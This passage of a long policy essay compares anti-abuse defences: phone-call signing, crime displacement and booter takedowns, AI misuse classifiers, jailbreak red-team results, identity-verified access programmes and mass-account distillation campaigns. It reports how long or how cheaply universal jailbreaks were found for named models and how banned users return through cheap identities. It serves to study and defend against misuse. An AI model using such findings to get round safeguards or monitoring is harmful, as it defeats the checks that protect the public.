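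Congress passed the law behind the system in 2019, and large carriers had to start signing calls on their internet-based networks by the end of June 2021. Small carriers got two more years. The FCC later shortened this extension to one year for small carriers without their own networks, because it found that they were likely to be the source of illegal robocalls, which are automated calls that play a recorded message (FCC, 2025). The original extension had therefore covered some of the carriers for which the rule mattered most.

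### Signatures that get lost

The signed record can travel only over internet-based networks. Much of the American phone system still uses older equipment, and a call that passes through any of it loses the record. Cloud Communications' *Non-IP Networks and STIR/SHAKEN* calls this a leading cause of unsigned calls. The recipient's carrier can't distinguish a call that lost a valid signature on the way from one that was never signed.

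This is the phone system's equivalent of the magnetic stripe, and robocallers have exploited it. A report by the telecoms company TNS, as described by Telecompetitor, found that the share of signed calls between smaller carriers fell by about a quarter in a year. According to the report, robocallers took advantage of these carriers' older circuits, which strip out the original signature. TransNexus's *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from June 2025* reports that more carriers had begun signing calls, but that the number of signatures lost in transit grew by even more. Both companies sell robocall-blocking products, and TransNexus's figures come from its own customers, so those figures may not represent the whole country.

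In 2025 the FCC proposed giving carriers two years either to replace the old equipment or to adopt another way of passing on the information. Carriers have had little financial reason to hurry. A shop that kept its old card terminal after 2015 had to cover losses from the forged cards it accepted, but a carrier whose old equipment drops a signature doesn't have to repay people the caller defrauds. UK Finance, the British banks' trade body, says that 17% of the scams in which customers transfer money begin by phone or text, yet only banks must refund the victims. Banks have an interest in making this argument because they want other companies to share the cost, but phone companies do have less financial incentive to stop these scams.

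### Valid signatures on unwanted calls

A robocaller can avoid spoofing by renting thousands of real numbers from an internet phone company, and the carrier can then truthfully give its calls an A. In a notice that December, the FCC (2025) said that robocallers had bypassed its protections by using the growing number of internet phone companies with access to numbers. The tactic is the same as registering a look-alike domain that passes every email authentication check.

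Some carriers also give an A to callers who don't qualify for it. When the FCC asked for comments on the system in 2025, eight responses complained about older networks and five about improper A grades, according to TransNexus' *Comments on STIR/SHAKEN efficacy*. Callers pay the carrier that grades their calls, so it has a reason to be generous. In May 2026 the FCC proposed stricter conditions for each grade and closer checks by carriers on the companies that send them calls. STI-GA (2026), the industry body that sets policy for the certificates, reports that more than 1,900 companies can sign calls and that it removed some after FCC enforcement. Removing a carrier disrupts its robocalling customers more than blocking a number does, but they can switch to another carrier.

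### What happened to robocalls

The call-blocking company YouMail counted 14.2 robocalls per person a month in early 2025 (FCC, 2025). In 2021, when signing became mandatory, it counted about 50 billion over the year, or roughly 13 per person a month. These totals include wanted calls, such as pharmacy reminders, so illegal calls could have fallen somewhat, but a large fall is unlikely.

Complaint figures are more encouraging. In Compliance's *FCC Releases Annual Robocall Report* says the FCC received 906,622 informal complaints about robocalls between 2020 and 2024, a significant decrease. But that is roughly one complaint for every 250,000 calls, and people may complain less because they have stopped answering unknown numbers. In May 2026, the FCC's *Statement of Commissioner Olivia Trusty* (Trusty, 2026) described uneven results after about five years, with some carriers following the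 rules inconsistently.

INCOMPAS and CCA (2025), two associations of carriers, argue that signing should not be judged by the number of robocalls. They say its purpose is to tell the recipient's carrier where a call came from and whether the caller had a right to the number. This is a fair description of the technology. A signature also makes it easier to trace an illegal call back to the carrier that let it in, even if the number was real. But the law that required signing was a law against robocalls, and the public hoped it would reduce them.

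Gmail got bulk senders to authenticate their mail by rejecting unauthenticated messages. A phone company that rejected unsigned calls today would block many honest callers whose signatures were lost in transit.

### How often crime moves

Criminologists have studied displacement for decades, mostly in physical places. They have also found the opposite effect, in which a measure reduces crime outside the area it protects. If a council puts cameras in one car park, for example, thieves may also avoid the one next door because they don't know how far the cameras reach.

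*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder or riskier. Across 574 separate checks for side effects, displacement appeared in 26% and a spread of benefits in 27%. Thirteen studies had enough data to compare the crime that moved to other places with the crime that the measure prevented. When crime did move, the amount was usually smaller than the amount prevented.

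The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* recommends using the percentages only as a general guide and explains that the reviewers recorded whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement or a spread of benefits. A single evaluation could supply several of the 574 checks. The 26% is the share of checks that found any displacement, not the share of blocked crime that moved.

Displacement is probably greater online. A burglar who finds a street well protected has to travel to another and learn its layout, and may give up, whereas someone with stolen card numbers can try a shop in another country within seconds. Online displacement is also harder to measure. Evaluators can count burglaries in the surrounding streets, but online they have no equivalent area to check, and a bank or phone company may never see where its attackers went. British banks could see counterfeiting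 move abroad only because the forged cards still drew on British accounts.

### Taking down attack-for-hire websites

Police action against booters, websites that flood other sites with traffic for a fee, provides a more direct test. Researchers can measure the results because some booters publish counts of their attacks and decoy machines on the internet can record many attacks as they happen.

*Booting the Booters* (Collier et al., 2019) compared several kinds of intervention using five years of such data. Widely publicised court cases had no consistent effect, and closing a single booter reduced attacks only briefly. Broader interventions reduced attacks for longer. Attacks were lower for 13 weeks after a large hacking forum closed the section where booters advertised. In December 2018 the FBI made arrests and seized a group of booters' domains, and attacks fell by a third for at least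 ten weeks.

*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu and colleagues, 2025) examined a larger international operation that seized booter domains in two waves, in December 2022 and May 2023. Over half of the sites seized in the first wave returned, typically within a day, and all of those seized in the second returned, typically within two. Their new addresses attracted 80% to 90% fewer visitors than the old ones. The first wave cut attacks worldwide by 20% to 40%, but for six weeks at most, and the second had little effect. Since the returning sites had lost most of their visitors, many customers had presumably moved to other booters.

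The operation may also have had some wider benefit. Discussions among users and operators suggested that they felt less safe, and some operators left the business. In an earlier campaign, Britain's National Crime Agency bought search advertisements warning people who looked for booters that such attacks were illegal. Collier and colleagues found that attacks on British targets stopped growing while the campaign ran, but attacks on American targets kept increasing. Many booter customers are young and only casually involved, so a warning may be enough to put them off.

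The general finding that displacement is usually incomplete therefore seems to hold online, at least for a while. The 26% figure can't be assumed to hold there, because nobody has run hundreds of comparable checks on online defences. Card counterfeiters and robocallers earn their living from this work and have little reason to stop at the first obstacle. British card fraud is probably the better guide to abuse of that kind. Much of it moved within three years, and bringing the total down took chip terminals in other countries and new checks on online purchases.

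## Misuse classifiers on AI models

A hosted AI model runs on its developer's servers. Every request and answer passes through them, so the developer can step in before the user receives anything. Phone companies and banks see much less, since phone companies don't listen to the calls they carry and a bank may learn of a scam only when the victim complains. Even so, the developer has to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, usually from the text alone.

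### The layers around a hosted model

*Preventing AI Misuse*, Clifford's guide for policymakers from the time of GPT-4, describes the main defences. Developers train the model to decline harmful requests (refusal training). They also add separate classifiers. An input classifier checks the user's request, and an output classifier checks the model's answer. Developers also monitor accounts over time, and a user who keeps triggering the filters may get a warning or lose access.

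The same layers were still in use in September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists refusals, classifiers and later detection of abuse as protections against people who want to use GPT-6 Astra for cyberattacks.

Refusal training used to be weak on its own. Clifford reports that OpenAI spent six months on safety measures for GPT-4 and cut rule-breaking responses by 82%, yet users jailbroke the model within 24 hours of release. Refusal training has since improved. On OpenAI's own collection of cyber jailbreaks, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%, so the share of requests not refused fell by about four-fifths. Most of the detailed public evidence about the classifiers comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

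### From written rules to a filter

Paul Graham could train his spam filter on thousands of real spam messages because everyone received them. Developers have no comparable supply of requests from people trying to build weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic makes artificial examples instead. The process starts with a "constitution", a list in ordinary English of what the filter should allow and what it should block. For chemical weapons, the allowed topics include high-school chemistry and common medicines, and the blocked ones include acquiring restricted chemicals. The developers then go through these steps:

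1. A language model without refusal training writes requests for every topic on both lists, and answers to go with them.
2. Other programs translate and reword the examples and combine them with known styles of jailbreak.
3. A language model also invents new attacks, which the developers add to the collection.
4. The developers mix in ordinary harmless requests and answers.
5. They train one classifier to score requests and another to score answers.

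The output classifier updates its score with each new word or part of a word. If the score passes a threshold, the system stops the answer partway through.

The blocked list defines what the classifier should catch, but without the allowed list it would tend to block chemistry in general. Sharma and colleagues greatly expanded the allowed list after the first version of their classifier refused far too much.

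### What the 2025 tests found

That first version covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on the vast majority of harmful requests in a subject. The attackers tried to get answers to ten questions. About 183 of those invited took an active part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total, though the figure could be as low as 3,200.

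None of the 113 reports the attackers submitted got answers to all ten questions, even when an answer needed only half the detail of an unprotected model's answer to count. When Sharma and colleagues required the full detail, the most successful attacker got six answers across all their reports. Many of the highest-scoring reports relied more on weaknesses in the scoring than in the filter, so the attackers probably learned less than their scores suggest.

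Universal jailbreaks matter because building a weapon takes many steps. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model based on the best attacker, who got six answers out of ten. If a project had ten steps that each needed a detailed answer, and the attacker had a 60% chance of getting each one, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This assumes that the steps are independent, but with a universal jailbreak they are not, because a method that gets one answer gets most of the others too. A patient attacker can also fill gaps from textbooks or other AI models.

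The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, too much for any company to sell it as a service. Sharma and colleagues therefore built a second version, with smaller classifiers and a new constitution limited to chemical weapons. They tested it with a large automated set of jailbreaks that used techniques absent from the training data. The classifiers cut the success rate of these attacks from 86% to under 5%. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, they raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. They added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

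The paper's best-known results therefore come from two different systems. The system that withstood thousands of hours of human attack was too impractical to use, and the version that could be used had been tested only automatically.

Sharma and colleagues also measured how much each layer contributed by running a random tenth of the requests from the human trial against several configurations. About 16% succeeded against a model with no safety training and 14% against one with refusal training. Adding the input classifier cut the rate to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%. The newer models' refusals are much better, so refusal training would probably contribute more today.

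### A cheaper successor and a less flattering retest

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the computation the method needs enough for everyday use. Their final system first applies a very simple test to numbers the AI model already computes while writing an answer, which adds almost no computation. The test sends about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier that reads both the request and the answer, and the system combines the two scores. Because a suspicious first result leads only to this second check, the developers can make the first test very sensitive without annoying many users. Gmail saved effort in a similar way by using sender reputation to decide most cases and analysing the words only in doubtful ones.

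The new system needed about one-fortieth of the computation of a single full classifier that reads everything. It would have refused 0.05% of requests in a month of real traffic.

| | First 2025 version | Second 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons covered | chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | chemical | chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear |
| Main test | about 4,720 hours of human attacks | automated attacks | 1,736 hours of human attacks |
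| Result | no attack answered all ten questions | success fell from 86% to under 5% | no attack answered all eight questions |
| Ordinary traffic refused | about 44% | 0.38 points more than before | 0.05% |

Human attackers made about 198,000 attempts on the 2026 version and found one serious flaw, which took 30 hours to find. Cunningham and colleagues call a flaw serious if an attack using it gets useful answers to more than five of the eight questions.

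They also tested the 2025 design, this time with its thresholds set to refuse about one in a thousand ordinary conversations. Attackers found 13 serious flaws in 695,000 attempts. Four of these flaws let attackers get answers to all eight questions, with half the detail an unprotected model would give, and took an average of 27 hours to find. The design that had survived the 2025 trial therefore failed once its refusal rate was low enough for customers to accept.

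The improvement in 2026 is less certain than the raw counts suggest. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have found 3.7 serious flaws on average, and would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The reductions in compute and refusals are much clearer. Cunningham and colleagues also mention that experts outside the bounty programme, using automated tools and a lot of effort, found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version that the paid participants had not fully broken.

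### Rewriting the rules for another danger

Sharma and colleagues say the constitution lets developers adapt quickly by changing the rules and generating new training data. Their results partly support this, since the same procedure produced working filters from both a broad constitution covering four kinds of weapon and a narrow one covering only chemical weapons.

Much of the system behind a misuse classifier can be reused for other subjects. A translated or reworded request poses the same problem whether it concerns a nerve agent or a virus, so the programs that vary the examples work for any subject. The stock of harmless conversations and the software that halts an answer also work for any subject. Other companies have developed similar tools. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that read a model's internal activity to detect cyber abuse, much as Anthropic's first-stage test does for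 weapons.

The protection itself doesn't transfer to other kinds of misuse. A filter trained on chemical weapons can't be expected to stop a romance scam, and a developer who wants to cover scams has to write new lists, choose new thresholds and pay people to attack the result. The false positive rate changes too. When Sharma and colleagues applied their improved method to the broader weapons constitution, the resulting filter refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic, several times the increase they measured for the chemical-weapons version. The figures are not exactly comparable, but a filter that covers more subjects will usually block more legitimate questions. Even the narrow filter produced more false positives among people asking about chemistry than among users in general.

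The method also depends on rules that can separate harmful from harmless text. Both papers tested it on weapons, where some topics have few innocent uses. A constitution for phishing would have to forbid emails that ask the reader to click on a link, which would also block most newsletters. Generating more training examples from that rule would not improve the rule.

### How long it takes to break the safeguards

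The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, attacks the safeguards of leading models by arrangement with their developers. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that its experts found universal jailbreaks for every system they had tested. They needed much longer for some than for others:

| System | Kind of request | Expert time needed |
|---|---|---|
| A leading model | biological misuse | 10 minutes |
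| A leading model released six months later | biological misuse | over 7 hours |
| One model, two kinds of request | biological misuse | about 5 hours |
| | other harmful requests | about 10 minutes |
| GPT-5.5 | cyberattacks | 6 hours |

Davies (2025), a member of the institute, reported the comparison within one model in a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*. The news site The Decoder reported the GPT-5.5 result. It also reported that OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but that a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version.

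Biology is better protected partly because companies worked on it first and put the most effort into it. AISI notes that some safeguards, such as extra monitoring models, cover only one category of request. It also suggests that subjects with few legitimate uses are easier to defend. Cybersecurity is difficult because a company repairing its software has to look for the same flaws as an intruder. OpenAI expected the safeguards on GPT-6 Astra to interrupt some legitimate security work and some tasks that seem unrelated to security.

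More capable models are not automatically better protected. AISI compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attack and found almost no relationship. The scores accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). AISI concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into them.

Later results from FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, support the same conclusion. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports a July 2026 test in which researchers ran the same automated attacks on four leading models and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. For Grok 4.5, the estimate was $58 for a jailbreak covering every subject tested and $24 for one covering only cyberattacks. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was under $300. The researchers found no universal jailbreak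 for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with their tools would cost more than $14,000.

Every weakness that FAR.AI found was of a known type for which other developers already had a defence. The methods therefore transfer reasonably well to any company willing to pay for them. Until all companies do, misusers can easily switch to a less protected model. Someone refused by Claude can ask Grok the same question, so Anthropic's extra spending on its filter protects the public only to the extent that rival models are less capable or equally well guarded.

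These prices depend on the attacker's skill. FAR.AI assumed a low-effort attacker, and found that an expert could discover about ten times as many universal jailbreaks for some models.

### Testing against people who adapt

The times and prices above seem inconsistent with the 1,736 hours that Anthropic's attackers spent without complete success, partly because those hours were spread across many people. In the 2025 trial, the total works out at about 26 hours for each active participant, and most participants presumably spent part of that time learning the same lessons as everyone else. An expert who has broken ten similar systems starts much further ahead. The systems and the standards for success also differed, so the two sets of hours are not directly comparable.

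In all of these tests, people or programs learned from failed attempts and tried again. A fixed list of attacks can't measure how well a filter will cope with this, because developers can train on the list, or on similar attacks, until the score is nearly perfect, while an attacker can try something that isn't on it. Lowd and Meek likewise found in 2005 that the spam filter that was more accurate in ordinary use was easier to defeat with their good-word attack.

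Fixed lists of known jailbreaks are still useful for checking that earlier fixes still work. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company tested GPT-6 Astra against the jailbreaks found in earlier rounds, then searched for new ones with its latest automated attackers. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI had used over 700,000 hours of graphics-chip time on such a search. It also promised to keep searching after release and to reproduce, fix and retest any jailbreak that outsiders report.

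This is patching, although the developer now does much of the attacking itself. That is an advantage over early spam filtering, because the developer can find many holes before a criminal does. Attackers are automating too, however. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks even for the best-defended systems.

### Does the model have enough information?

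All of this assumes that a good enough classifier could recognise misuse from the text. In *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute this. Their main example is phishing. An email that tells someone to open an attachment before a deadline is an ordinary email. The attachment makes it malicious, and the model has no access to the attachment, so it could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

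The argument also applies to biological weapons. Most of what a would-be attacker needs to ask concerns general laboratory work, so a model that was certain never to help would have to refuse all bioengineering requests. Disinformation has the same problem, since a propagandist can ask for an accurate summary of a news story and add the misleading context afterwards.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse should sit mainly downstream, where attackers use what the model has produced. For phishing, that means email scanners and lists of dangerous links. They make an exception for material that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children. They also think it is much easier to judge an account's whole history than a single request.

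Narayanan and Kapoor had first listed fake nudes of real people as another exception, but a reader persuaded them otherwise. The model has no information about whether the person in the picture consented, so it can prevent abuse only by refusing to produce any nudes. Many developers accept that restriction, and Narayanan and Kapoor agree that it is worthwhile, because people lose much less when a model won't produce nudes than when it won't write emails.

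In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) replied that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the wider system, and that ruling out either kind altogether is unhelpful. The correction about nudes already implies much of this. It replaces a claim about what models can know with a question about what is lost when a model refuses, and the answer varies by subject.

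The later evidence supports each side on a different subject. On weapons, Anthropic's filter blocked most attacks while refusing one request in 2,000, far too few to amount to refusing help with science. Narayanan and Kapoor were too pessimistic about how precisely a classifier could separate dangerous chemistry from ordinary chemistry. But the 2026 system examines only the conversation, so it has no more context than the model does. Someone who asks only questions that a biology student might ask will rightly pass. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument has held up well on phishing. There is no evidence in the tests of constitutional classifiers that a better filter could tell which of two identical emails will carry a malicious link.

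Rescorla's working draft *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (July 2026) is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's position. Rescorla calls the safeguards on hosted models "modestly effective" and expects the contest between attackers and developers to continue for the foreseeable future. Sophisticated attackers can avoid the safeguards by running an open-weight model. He therefore wants policy to focus on the harm that people do with AI, and describes the right measures as "inherently domain specific": proof of origin for news photographs, better software against hackers, and controls on raw materials for weapons.

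That implies fragmented defences. If the dependable ones are all downstream of the model, each kind of misuse will need its own, whereas developers can at least reuse the same method to train model filters for different kinds of misuse. "Modestly effective" also averages over very different cases. It seems to overstate the protection on a model that can be broken for $58 and understate it on one that withstood every attack FAR.AI tried.

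### DNA orders as a downstream defence

For weapons, Rescorla expects most of the defence to take place in the physical world. The authorities can restrict the ingredients and watch for people trying to buy them. Biologists who need a piece of DNA usually order it from a company that manufactures it, and these companies can check their orders for dangerous sequences.

Screening these orders has the main advantages that Narayanan and Kapoor claim for downstream defences. It works whether the customer got the sequence from a chatbot, an open-weight model or a scientific journal, just as an email scanner works on phishing emails no matter who wrote them. The company also has information that a chatbot lacks, such as the exact sequence and a delivery address.

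But the screening software is itself a classifier, which checks orders for similarity to sequences already known to be dangerous. AI design tools can propose sequences that look unfamiliar but might do the same thing. In 2025 the software's developers had to patch it to catch such sequences, so moving the defence downstream did not end the need for patching.

A downstream defence can therefore be as narrow as a filter on a model. Order screening also covers only biology, and only customers of companies that screen. Restricting a scarce ingredient is more structural, because a new sequence or a cleverly worded request doesn't produce the ingredient. Nuclear weapons are the clearest case. Rescorla cites an experiment in which two physicists designed a plausible bomb from published sources, and points out that the material is much harder to get than the design.

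Model safeguards and order screening work better together than either does alone. If each missed one dangerous project in 20 and their failures were unrelated, both would miss only one in 400. AI design tools make related failures more likely, because an attacker could use AI both to plan the project and to disguise the order.

### How many misses are acceptable

A spam filter that misses one message in a thousand is excellent because spammers need volume, but someone trying to build a weapon doesn't need volume. If each attempt independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting past a classifier, a person who tried 1,000 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Clifford warned that a single case of misuse could be catastrophic with sufficiently powerful models.

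Anthropic's 2026 system did much better than that, with one serious flaw found in about 198,000 attempts. A real attacker would also have to avoid losing their account while making those attempts. But an attacker who finds a method can share it, so the relevant number is the total number of attempts by all attackers. A spam filter's misses are spread over many separate campaigns, whereas a universal jailbreak posted on a forum gives every reader the same access until the developer fixes the flaw.

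The acceptable number of false alarms is higher too. Suppose a billion requests include ten from people seriously trying to build a weapon, and a filter stops nine of them while refusing 0.05% of everything else. It would refuse about 500,000 honest requests, or about 56,000 for each attacker stopped. If each refusal wasted a dollar's worth of someone's time, stopping one attacker would cost $56,000. That would be well worth paying if the attempt had even a small chance of killing thousands of people, but far too much to prevent a $5,000 fraud. Fraud is much more common than weapon-making, which lowers the cost of stopping each case, but honest requests that resemble fraud are also much more common, which raises it.

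This helps to explain why developers have built their strongest classifiers for weapons and cyberattacks and have not extended them to ordinary scams, even though the same training method could be applied there. Cyberattacks are a difficult case because they could do enormous damage, but a huge number of honest people make similar requests. OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of cyber requests from accounts that the company considers higher risk, so the model's answer to a question about a software flaw now depends partly on who is asking.

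## Verified access to powerful AI models

If a model's answer depends on who is asking, the developer has to find out who that is, and an email address and card number reveal very little. This matters most in cybersecurity. A penetration tester, whom a company pays to try to break into its network, sends much the same requests as a criminal. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore ask some users to prove their identity, and loosen safeguards for those they approve.

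### One face per account

An individual usually proves their identity with a physical passport, driving licence or similar ID, and sometimes a selfie to compare with the photograph. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, an organisation gives its legal name and address and may need a registration or tax number, which OpenAI can check against official records. Each person can verify only one account or organisation, and OpenAI may block anyone who tries to verify more. This makes it harder for one person to create many verified accounts than to create many email accounts.

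Verifying someone's identity doesn't show that they are honest, just as a valid signature on an email doesn't show that its sender is honest. Before loosening the safeguards for someone, both companies also ask what work the person does, and they limit what the person may do with the model.

### Programmes for security professionals

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added higher tiers, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reported. OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026.

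| Tier | Who can apply | Work it is meant for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | organisations and individual adults | finding and fixing flaws, analysing malicious software, responding to attacks |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | organisations | authorised break-in tests, writing code that exploits a flaw |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | organisations and individuals | much the same as Daybreak Blue |
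| Anthropic, Red Team Access | organisations, up to 75 users | much the same as Daybreak Red |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | organisations, up to 25 users | break-in tests on critical systems such as power grids |

With Daybreak Blue, several of OpenAI's models refuse fewer security requests, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra keep their standard safeguards. Only Daybreak Red loosens the safeguards on those two models. Organisations with Red access can also use models specialised for security work, although the newest, GPT-6 Cyber, requires further approval.

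Anthropic has quickly widened access to its Mythos models. In April 2026 it gave a small group of organisations access to the first of them, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). By October an individual on an ordinary paid plan could apply to use Mythos for defensive work, and Anthropic promised a decision in about two days.

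The higher tiers require much more evidence. A company's own testing team must name its leader, document the company's security programme and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. An outside testing firm can show an industry accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw. Everyone with Red Team Access must work for an organisation that runs background checks. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government.

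In every tier, Anthropic forbids extortion, election interference and attacks that knock services offline, and its biology safeguards stay on whatever security work a user is cleared to do. It runs several verification programmes through one portal, according to its *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console*. The same software and identity checks can therefore serve many purposes, but someone still has to decide which qualifications count for each kind of danger, because a certificate in penetration testing is not evidence of a person's reasons for asking about biological viruses.

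An approved account is also worth stealing, so both companies have adopted phishing-resistant login. OpenAI requires individuals in Daybreak to have a physical security key, doesn't accept a passkey that synchronises between devices as a substitute, and turns off password login on their accounts. Anthropic already requires phishing-resistant login for its two higher tiers and will require it for Defense Access from December 15, 2026. Security keys, which Google gave its staff to stop password theft, now also make it harder to misuse an AI model through someone else's account.

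### What the companies keep, and how access ends

Anthropic normally requires users in its programme to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse. Organisations that already have an exemption can keep it for work on their own systems. OpenAI doesn't automatically exempt approved users from data retention either.

OpenAI's terms make an organisation responsible for everything anyone does with its approved credentials. The organisation can't share or resell access, and must report any suspected misuse immediately. OpenAI can suspend or end access at its discretion, without a refund. Anthropic likewise reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies. According to OpenAI, individuals can also lose access simply by removing the last qualifying security key from their account. They then have to verify their identity again, and OpenAI may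 turn them down.

### Why a monitor can miss most requests

These programmes make the most sense if misuse takes many requests. Someone without much training who wanted to build a biological weapon would probably need help repeatedly, as one step after another went wrong. The developer then needs monitoring that will probably notice one of the attempts, and a ban that the person can't easily get round, but not a model that resists every jailbreak.

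Suppose a project needs 100 harmful answers, and monitoring catches only 3% of the requests. The chance of catching at least one request, and so exposing the account before the project is finished, is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%.

This assumes that a ban ends the project. But a banned user keeps the answers they already have and can continue from another account, so what the project costs them depends on the price of a new identity:

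cost of the project ≈ (1 + number of requests × chance of detection) × cost of an identity

An attacker who makes 100 requests, each with a 3% chance of detection, can expect three bans and needs about four identities. If each identity costs ten cents, the price of getting past some phone checks, the total is 40 cents. Raising the detection rate tenfold, to 30%, would increase this only to $3.10. If the developer instead requires a passport and a matching face, and the attacker has to pay other people $2,000 each to lend theirs, four identities cost $8,000 and several other people know something about the plan.

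The argument has limits even when identities are expensive. If 20 people attempted the same project, on average one would finish it undetected, so a developer that noticed several serious attempts would have to tighten its monitoring or close the service. If a model were so capable that a single answer was enough, monitoring would have only one chance to catch the misuse. A few missed requests matter less in cybercrime, because thousands of people already do it for a living and the main danger is that AI makes their work cheaper, so the harm depends more on how many requests are missed.

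Repeated checks also raise the risk of false alarms for honest users. Someone who makes 10,000 requests a year has about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm, even if the monitoring wrongly flags only one request in 100,000. An automatic ban at the first alarm would punish the heaviest users, so a person should review the account first.

### Twenty-four thousand false accounts

Cheap identities have already undermined bans on a large scale. Distillation means training one AI model on the answers of another. Developers often do this with their own models, but competitors can also do it to copy a model's abilities. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China,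 so the companies used resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, and new accounts replaced those that Anthropic banned.

The 24,000 accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each. At ten cents per account, opening them all would have cost $2,400, a trivial sum for a company that trains AI models. But if each account had required a different person's passport and face, the companies would have had to recruit 24,000 people.

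Individual requests in these campaigns often looked harmless. Anthropic recognised the campaigns by comparing large numbers of accounts, which an input classifier reading one request at a time can't do. The copiers also had a lot of other traffic to hide in. Rescorla cites a report that OpenAI was handling over 2 billion queries a day in 2025, and 16 million is less than 1% of that. A weapons project would involve far fewer requests, although each would probably look more suspicious than the copiers' coding and data analysis requests.

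Vetting did not keep fraud out of special programmes. Anthropic said that people setting up fraudulent accounts most often exploited educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, and it tightened the checks on all three. Eight months later, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that the company's newer methods had cut the data that copiers collected by around 90% to 99%. The same cut to the earlier 16 million exchanges would leave between 160,000 and 1.6 million. Even the lower figure is more than the total for DeepSeek's whole campaign, which was about 150,000 exchanges.

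### Costs for honest users

Identity checks create a store of documents and faces that criminals would like to steal, and people can't change their face after a theft as they could a password. Persona, an outside company, holds the IDs and selfies that Claude's users submit. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says that Anthropic can look at these records, for instance to consider an appeal, but doesn't copy the images or use them to train its models. The check turns the selfie into a template of the person's facial geometry, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*. Discord, a chat service, chose Persona for age checks in February 2026 but reversed the decision after users objected.

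Data retention carries a different risk for security teams. Their requests may describe unfixed flaws in their own systems, which an intruder who obtained the records could exploit. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control.

Many capable defenders also fall outside the higher tiers. Independent researchers can't apply for Daybreak Red or Red Team Access. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation must have been registered for at least a year and employ two certified testers. Daybreak isn't available in every region, and OpenAI's support staff can't overrule a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI also removed some individuals' Daybreak Blue access after finding a fault in its verification process, and told them to apply again. Anthropic works with the US government to decide who gets Specialized Access, so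 a foreign power company's access may depend partly on another country's government.

These defenders, like attackers, can use the ordinary models with the usual refusals or download a model without verifying their identity.

### Models that need no account

These checks don't apply to open-weight models. Such models may still have been trained to refuse harmful requests, but Rescorla says users can remove this training fairly easily with little loss of ability, and that uncensored versions of popular models are already widely available. Developers can't withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. Identity checks on hosted models therefore protect the public only from abilities that open-weight models don't yet have.

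Epoch AI, a research group, found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months in overall ability during early 2026. For cybersecurity, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI, October 2026) found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the leading closed models had six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put China's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind in overall ability on December 3, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days.

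| Source | Date | Ability | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | overall | about 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | overall | about 3 months |

The lag depends on the task. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a closed model from February on short security tasks, but only one from the previous November on longer attacks against simulated networks. AISI had earlier measured a lag of six to ten months, so the lag had narrowed on AISI's tests. Barry's later estimate is slightly longer, but it came from different tests, so it doesn't show that the lag has widened again.

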